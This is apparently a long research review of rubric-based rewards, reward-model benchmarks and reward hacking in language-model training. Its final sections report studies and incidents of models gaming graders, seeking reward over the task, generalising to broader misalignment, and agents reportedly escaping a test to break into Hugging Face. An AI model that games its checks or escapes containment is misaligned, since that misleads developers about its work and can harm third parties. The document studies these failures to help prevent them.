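In a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. An answer that defines opportunity cost wrongly but gives an example and explains its terms still earns 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a route to reward hacking and groups criteria that must all hold. If the definition and the example formed one item with a weight of 8, the wrong definition would reduce the reward to 0.2. But an answer that explains its terms and defines the concept correctly without giving an example would also drop from 0.7 to 0.2, so grouping gives less credit for partial success.

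A criterion's effect on the reward may not match its written weight. For example, if a judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, it might average 0.95 for responses that meet a clear criterion and 0.05 for those that don't, but 0.60 and 0.40 on a vaguer one. With equal weights, meeting the clear criterion then raises the reward 4.5 times as much on average. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to equalise these gaps, using the true labels to calculate them. The share of response groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise around it. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

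### Rising scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies trained on rubrics really improve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected:

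| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

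The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response had left out, and in 29% the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Training the medical policy with a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original's on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so this bias is unlikely to explain the panel's preference for the shorter originals.

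Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contain. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A policy can meet more inclusion criteria by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and the trained policy's answers did become longer and contain more false claims. The evidence is correlational, with one training run per configuration, but the same pattern appeared on HealthBench.

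The study also offers a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is absent. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But because the signal depends on the same rubric, it can't reveal a missing criterion.

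In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added known biases to the reward. Qwen3-4B was trained on a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for itself. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to get the bonus, and the normal score fell or stopped rising.

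Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the word bonus at about step 116 and the self-praise bonus at about step 478. Early in training, responses with the favoured words had slightly better odds of being good than other responses, while self-praising responses had about half the odds of those without self-praise. Training for good answers therefore made the favoured words more common, but not self-praise. The bonus is artificially large, but the result suggests that a policy will first exploit the biases that usually accompany good answers.

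### Dropping criteria at random

A policy trained on a fixed rubric always optimizes for the same criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Suppose one response beats its group because it meets a single criterion of weight 4, and another because it meets four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the two responses keep the same average lead, but the first one's lead varies twice as much from step to step. Yang and colleagues' intuition, which is not an established mechanism, is that this should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement.

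They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the policy on hard HealthBench questions rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the last 200 of 600 steps from 28.2% to 30.1%. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, dropout raised its average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

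Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it, and the two peaks were about equally high. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because if two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and improved the results further.

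### Charging for unnecessary sentences

A standard rubric reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that a response includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, they give each criterion one unit of credit and divide it among the sentences that address it, so three sentences repeating one definition get a third each. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. Their reward, called FORK, is in its simplest form the harmonic mean of the two:

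r = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The explanation of opportunity cost that earned 0.7 has ten sentences. If six of them are necessary and correct, FORK gives it 0.65. If the policy then adds ten sentences, one that supplies the missing example and nine that are padding, the standard reward rises to 1.0, but precision falls from 6/10 to 7/20 and FORK's reward falls to 0.52.

On medical questions, with GPT-5.4 grading the results, the rewards compared as follows:

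| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against the original model | Length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

FORK kept most of the gain in recall and removed most of the padding. Adding one criterion for necessity and one for correctness to the rubric left the win rate at 4.3%, probably because two more items among many change the total very little. Using a judge's overall preference as the reward, with no precision score, gave a win rate nearly as high as FORK's, but the responses covered less of the wanted content.

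FORK still depends on a model's ability to recognise a false statement. The training judge's verdicts on factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three frontier models. Its direct judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53, which is why FORK uses the credit system.

### Judges that run code

Some criteria need no judgement. A program can count words, look for a forbidden term or test whether a file has a valid format, all of which a language model does unreliably by reading. Liu and Wang built ReVeR, a generative reward model that writes and runs Python for such criteria and reads the response for the rest. It also separates hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles scored between 0 and 100:

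score = number of hard rules met + (average score on the principles) / 101

A response that meets two hard rules scores at least 2, while one that meets only one scores at most 1.99, so good style can't make up for a broken rule. Meeting one rule can still make up for breaking another, because all the rules count equally.

At 4 billion parameters, ReVeR trained better policies on average than pairwise rubric reward models twice its size, with the clearest advantage in following instructions. The most accurate pairwise model produced a policy whose responses said it had complied with the instructions, but it followed them worse than before training. Wang's group had deliberately rewarded similar self-praise.

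Code can't test whether an explanation is clear or a diagnosis is sensible, and a program may check too little. In the Spanish example, the program that Viswanathan's judge used to check the language also gave the jumbled text the maximum score.

### Ignoring criteria the judge can't apply consistently

A judge may mark the same response differently each time, and GRPO treats the resulting differences between responses as real. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge mark each response five times. If four responses meet a criterion in 5, 5, 0 and 0 of the markings, the criterion separates them reliably. If the counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, the differences are probably noise, and the method leaves the criterion out of that group's reward.

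The reliability of an average of K markings is

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

where φ is the share of the variation in single markings that comes from stable differences between responses. If φ is 0.2, one marking is 20% reliable and the average of five is 56% reliable. The method keeps a criterion when it is sufficiently probable that ρ is at least one half.

On HealthBench, more than 40% of the training signals came from unstable criteria. Filtering raised the average score across five test sets in medicine, finance, law and other professions from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Yin and colleagues report that filtering adds less than 3% to training time, but the baseline also averages repeated judgments, so the figure excludes most of the time spent judging five times.

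A judge can also be consistently wrong, and this filter would keep its mistakes. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's output, its scores became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for such errors more directly by removing the evidence a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

The evidence conflicts on POW3R, a related method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ. It beat the standard reward in Yin's experiments but did worse than using no remedy in Yang's. Yin's group tested on new prompts from the benchmarks used in training, while Yang's group used different benchmarks and a stronger judge, which may explain the disagreement.

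### What nobody wrote down

All these remedies rely on a list of criteria, which may omit what matters most. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training starts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses questions that can't be answered from the evidence to show how serious a defect can be. In one case, a model-written rubric had no adequate penalty for false certainty, so a response that claimed without support that a probability was exactly 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest response.

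An explanation of opportunity cost could likewise meet all three criteria, wrongly add that money already spent is part of the cost, and still earn 1.0. Someone could add a criterion against that error, but there are too many possible errors to list. FORK's check for factual correctness covers some of them without a list. However, FORK defines a necessary sentence as one that helps to meet a written criterion. If a doctor's answer includes a warning that is vital for one patient but absent from the rubric, the standard reward gives no credit for it, and FORK lowers the score.

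## 2024–2026: how reward models are tested, and what the tests predict

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the result. This takes a full training run for every reward model, so few groups can do it for more than a handful. Researchers usually measure the reward model's accuracy instead, which is how often it scores the better of two responses higher. Measuring accuracy takes little compute, but it helps in choosing a reward model only if more accurate models lead to better policies.

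### From pairs to groups of four

Developers used to measure a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons held out from training, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, one of which is better for a reason that people can verify, such as a bug in the other. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if it scores the better one higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

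The prompts cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In many of the hard chat pairs, the worse response looks polished but answers a slightly different question. The overall score averages the four sections and a set of older preference data, which has half the weight of each section. The best model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four sections and 74.3 on the older data, for an overall score of (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3)/4.5 = 89.0.

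In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this kind of shortcut. The wrong response contains a subtle error, and the benchmark varies the style of both responses. In the hard pairs, the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for an updated version of the Skywork model that reached about 94% on RewardBench. The updated version chose correctly 88.9% of the time when style favoured the right response, 71.9% when the styles matched, and 42.1% on the hard pairs, where random guessing would score about 50%.

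Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, objected to testing reward models on artificial errors because a policy in training makes natural ones. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. Given a right and a wrong response from the second part, the best reward model chose the right one 69% of the time.

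For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most sections the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format. If a model scores the good response above any given bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will score the good response above all three bad ones only 73% of the time. A new section, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among its scores for the right ones.

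*Skill-RM* (2026) compares several kinds of reward model on the newer tests:

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Conventional | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Auto-Rubric, 32 billion | Uses written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Reasons before judging | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| RRM, 32 billion | Reasons before judging | 70.1 | 85.4 |

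A small conventional model thus outscored judges four times its size that write out their reasoning. A version trained on 40 million preference pairs reached 96.0% on RM-Bench, including 93.5% on the hard pairs, so enough data can largely remove the style bias that the benchmark measures. Judging whether a response follows precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, remained difficult, and the leading model scored 66.3% on that section of RewardBench 2.

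### Do better scores lead to better policies?

Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Each one labelled responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The best trained model scored 38 points above the original Llama, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

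Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted them slightly better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, so by then the benchmark did not help in choosing among the leading models. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and Frick and colleagues identified the best measure only after comparing many.

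Malik and colleagues looked at best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning separately. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. Their RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy, which averaged 54.1 before training:

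| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu models, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately weak ones | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu models, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Within the first group, a 19-point difference in benchmark score made almost no difference to the outcome. Across all 17 runs, the paper's figures give a correlation of +0.72 between benchmark score and the final policy's performance, but without the three weak models the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but using it to pick the best of the others would have led to a bad choice for this policy.

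RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same model family as the policy, and advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. The evidence for the family effect comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, and the experiment doesn't explain why it occurs.

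Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment, reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data but with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that each substitute achieved. If training on the true standard raises a policy's score from 2 to 6, for example, and training on the substitute raises it to 5, the share is 75%.

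Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for only about 41% of the variation in PPO outcomes, and policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform very differently. Predictions were worse for mathematics, where accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on the same prompts under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly.

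Judges that reason before they score have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) trained one policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with Microsoft's RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three preference benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general questions, science, programming and instruction following, while the other kept improving. Newer benchmarks do not necessarily predict results well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and that the two older personalised tests used for comparison did worse.

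### Accurate scores that are too close together

One reason for the gap between accuracy and training results is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores for a policy's typical responses are spread:

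Var = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ]

Here y is a response that the policy generates for prompt x, and r̄(x) is the average score of such responses. They proved that, however accurate the reward model is, the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a prompt and is equally likely to write any of them. Two reward models score the responses as follows:

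| Response | True quality | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B gets responses 2 and 3 the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. But A's variance is 0.000125 and B's is 0.092. In a small step of ordinary policy-gradient training, the true quality of the policy's responses rises in proportion to

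Σ (score − average score) × (quality − average quality)

summed over the four responses. This is 0.010 for A and 0.210 for B, so the policy initially improves 21 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. They used ArmoRM as the true standard and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, including a copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but squeezed its scores together. They put all the models on the same overall scale so that differences in units would not affect the results. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement. Accuracy on standard test responses had a correlation of −0.51, which was negative partly because of the artificial copy. An average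 of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

During the first two passes of training, an imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so a wide spread of scores gives a faster start but doesn't protect against overoptimisation. In another experiment, training with the reward model that had the widest spread raised that model's score the most but didn't produce the greatest true improvement, because the model was inaccurate.

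Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate very good responses from very bad ones but give similar scores to everything a particular policy usually writes. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with the same four public reward models, different reward models worked best for different policies, which a single ranking can't reflect. In best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n results much better than they predict the results of training.

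### Does GRPO remove the problem?

These experiments mainly used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.011 for A and 0.303 for B. After the division, the sums become 0.89 for A and 0.69 for B, so the more accurate model now improves the policy about 1.3 times as fast. The division solves the problem when the scores have no noise.

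Real scores contain noise, and the division amplifies it too. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Model A then ranks neighbouring responses correctly only 64% of the time, because the true gap between them is 0.01. B's smallest gap is 0.2, so the noise hardly affects its ranking. After the division, A's scores count as much as B's, even though A's are mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Halving the standard deviation of the scores therefore quadruples that minimum, if nothing else changes.

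*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. This made responses better and more varied with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division. It treats the variance as an estimate of how sharply the objective curves for each prompt, so the division allows larger steps where the objective curves less. It proves that this speeds up training under certain assumptions.

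The two findings are compatible, because the division helps when the gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality and does harm when they are mostly noise. GRPO therefore avoids slow learning but needs precise scores. A pairwise accuracy test doesn't measure that precision, because it counts a correct ranking the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 0.5.

### Tests for reasoning and agents

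Most of these benchmarks contain ordinary chat responses. ProcessBench suits reasoning models better because it tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. For agents, *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests how well reward models score individual steps in tool use. The benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares whole runs, including how well an agent keeps to a consistent plan and recovers from errors.

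*SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for software agents, also checks calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 succeed. Versions trained on five mixtures of data achieved similar success rates when choosing among 32 attempts, between 59.6% and 61.2%. Their average calibration error ranged from 3.4 to 13.8 percentage points, a difference that a test based only on selection would not have shown.

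*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of testing to research reports that agents write after searching many sources. The benchmark has 331 groups of two to four reports on the same question, mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The reports in a group differ in length by no more than 10%, so a judge can't succeed by choosing the longest.

| Judge | Picks the better of two | Picks the best of three | Ranks all three correctly |
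|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 68.1% | 66.7% | 47.8% |
| Allen Institute reward model, 70 billion | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% |

The Skywork model that led on RewardBench 2 did much worse than general language models at judging these reports, though Liu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the older benchmarks generally did better. The judges' ranking also depends heavily on the test format. GPT-4.1 was the best at choosing between two reports but did worse than both conventional reward models when choosing among three.

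How a judge scores reports mattered even more. When language models rated each report separately instead of comparing them, accuracy fell by 25 to 28 points on average, because most of the ratings were 80 or 85. This is an extreme case of the low-variance problem, and dividing by the standard deviation can't separate identical scores. Comparing reports side by side avoids the ties, but changing the order of the reports shifted accuracy by up to 7 points.

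### Old answers, old labels

Contamination makes some benchmark scores unreliable. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. RM-Bench reuses prompts from RewardBench, so the same overlap could affect its scores too. Malik and colleagues used new prompts to avoid this, but their benchmark has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on it.

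The labels also come from older models, and much stronger ones now exist. For the factuality section of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o judged which responses were accurate, and the researchers dropped about 30% of the examples because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. DeepResearch RewardBench takes its labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which applied detailed rubrics, and people with doctoral training removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, while a judge that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model scores 100%. Liu and colleagues examined 52 errors by hand and found that in 63.5% of them the judge had given credit for qualities outside the rubric, though some of these could be faults in the rubric.

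These tests include few long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1's responses to competition problems are several times as long as a typical report in Liu's benchmark. *Aligning Agents via Planning* cites Long-RewardBench, a test in which many reward models became substantially less accurate as the input got longer.

A fixed set of test responses also can't reflect how the policy's responses change during training. Testing the reward model on the policy's own responses could address this, but the evidence is mixed. Razin's group found that reward models with low accuracy on those responses worked poorly, even when they did well on standard test responses. Wen and colleagues found that using the policy's responses did not consistently improve the tests' predictions.

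Existing benchmarks predict how well a reward model will work for best-of-n selection with fairly close to the reliability expected in a mature field. They are less useful for reinforcement learning, where they can rule out a very poor reward model but can't reliably show which of two decent ones is better. That conclusion comes mainly from chat models of at most 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO, PPO or RLOO. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a large reasoning model, and in February 2026 Pan and colleagues still described the link between accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood. A developer choosing between two good reward models for reinforcement learning still has to train a policy with each.

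## 2025–2026: what models learn when the reward is flawed

A policy trained with a flawed reward can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. Rubric rewards have risen while the answers got worse, and R1's helpfulness reward rose while its Codeforces performance fell. By 2026 researchers were also asking what else such a policy learns, particularly whether it learns to infer what its grader rewards.

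### Why stronger optimisation finds more flaws

As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Suppose the reference model writes an honest solution half the time, and the reward for it is 1. An exploit earns 1.5, but the reference model produces it only once in 100,000 attempts. After training, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions is

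(0.00001 / 0.5) × exp(0.5/β)

| β | Exploits as a share of the two |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.03 | 99.7% |

A lower β means stronger optimisation. At β = 0.10 a developer who read a hundred responses would probably see nothing wrong.

More capable policies make reward hacking worse because they can find exploits that a weaker policy would never produce. An agent with tools may also be able to reach the files and programs that determine its score. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. Anthropic has said, including in a post of 31 August 2026, that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

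With a pass/fail check, though, a right answer and an accepted wrong answer both earn 1, so the exponentials in the same formula cancel and the ratio between the two answers' probabilities does not change. In theory, then, RLVR should not make exploits more common relative to honest successes.

### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested that prediction in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate was always the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

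Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one accepted wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% and true accuracy was 84.0%. The ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median run ended with a slightly lower share than it started with. At three times the learning rate, however, all ten runs moved towards the shared wrong answer, by an average of 60 percentage points.

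The cause is that one set of parameters serves every problem. Suppose the policy passes the checker on 60% of its attempts. A wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.4 on problems that accept it and −0.6 on problems that reject it. If 80% of problems accept it, the net push is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.20, and the answer spreads. If only 10% accept it, the push is −0.50. In this simplified case the general formula is

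push = u − V

where u is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the policy's pass rate. Once V has risen to 90%, even the answer that 80% of problems accept begins to lose ground. Real models are less tidy, because they don't write the wrong answer equally often on every problem, and an update on one problem doesn't carry over equally to all the others. As a control, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate parameters, and the number of problems sharing the wrong answer stopped mattering.

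A checker that accepts a different wrong number on each question is therefore less dangerous than one that accepts the same stock phrase on every question, even if both make the same number of errors. In these experiments, true accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of errors.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree. In some studies, random errors in up to 20% of verdicts lowered performance by less than a point, or the trained policy's wrong programs were ones the base model already wrote. In others, a small amount of hacking in the training data grew under reinforcement learning. The hypothesis fits both sets of findings, but multiplication tables are very different from coding agents, and nobody has yet used it to predict the outcome of a large training run.

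Reward hacking can also spread to new kinds of flaw. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, plus one secure checker for comparison. After fine-tuning, models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family much more often exploited flaws held out of training, whether or not the prompt asked them to, which memorising specific exploits can't explain.

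### Hacking without seeking, and seeking without hacking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, two behaviors that researchers often confuse. Reward seeking is reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on that reasoning, whether or not the designers intended the result.

Meinke illustrates hacking without seeking with an old example, a program trained to play a boat-racing game. Anthropic explains that the game gave points for checkpoints, and the program circled them endlessly instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a reward or a grader. Meinke's example of seeking without hacking is a model that notices it could make a set of tests pass without solving the problem, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly.

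The distinction matters because the model in the second case behaves exactly as its developers want. An answer check gives it the full reward, so training does not push it to change the reasoning behind its decision. If the model later concludes that nobody is checking, or that the grader is easy to fool, the same reasoning leads it to use the exploit.

### What spreads beyond the hacked task

The best-known evidence that reward hacking has wider effects comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of work as showing that training models on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to the models learning to treat the grader's approval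 as a separate target from doing the task.

One countermeasure that follows from that explanation is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the exploit. A model that uses the exploit is then no longer going against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, citing a 2026 study by Dubiński's group which found that such interventions can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Developers can avoid the problem by removing exploits from the training environment, but only the exploits they know about.

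Another Anthropic study, in August 2026, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced some of this effect in open models, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the most misaligned. Misalignment was higher in a version of the training where the model reasoned about the exploit.

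Meinke sees the same mechanism in a July 2026 incident. While looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so Meinke argues that the agents must have generalised from the pursuit of reward. That is plausible, but a simpler habit of finishing the task by any available means would produce the same behaviour.

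### Measuring reward seeking

Chains of thought provide some direct evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tests designed to provoke reward seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

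Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change:

1. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one harmless coding style, such as building lists in a single compact line, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model turns the description into about 9,200 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what each party prefers, but never how AI models respond.
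3. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbs the claims as background knowledge.
4. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies solve the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the compact style.

The result is the grader gap:

gap = rate(grader wants the style, users don't) − rate(users want the style, grader doesn't)

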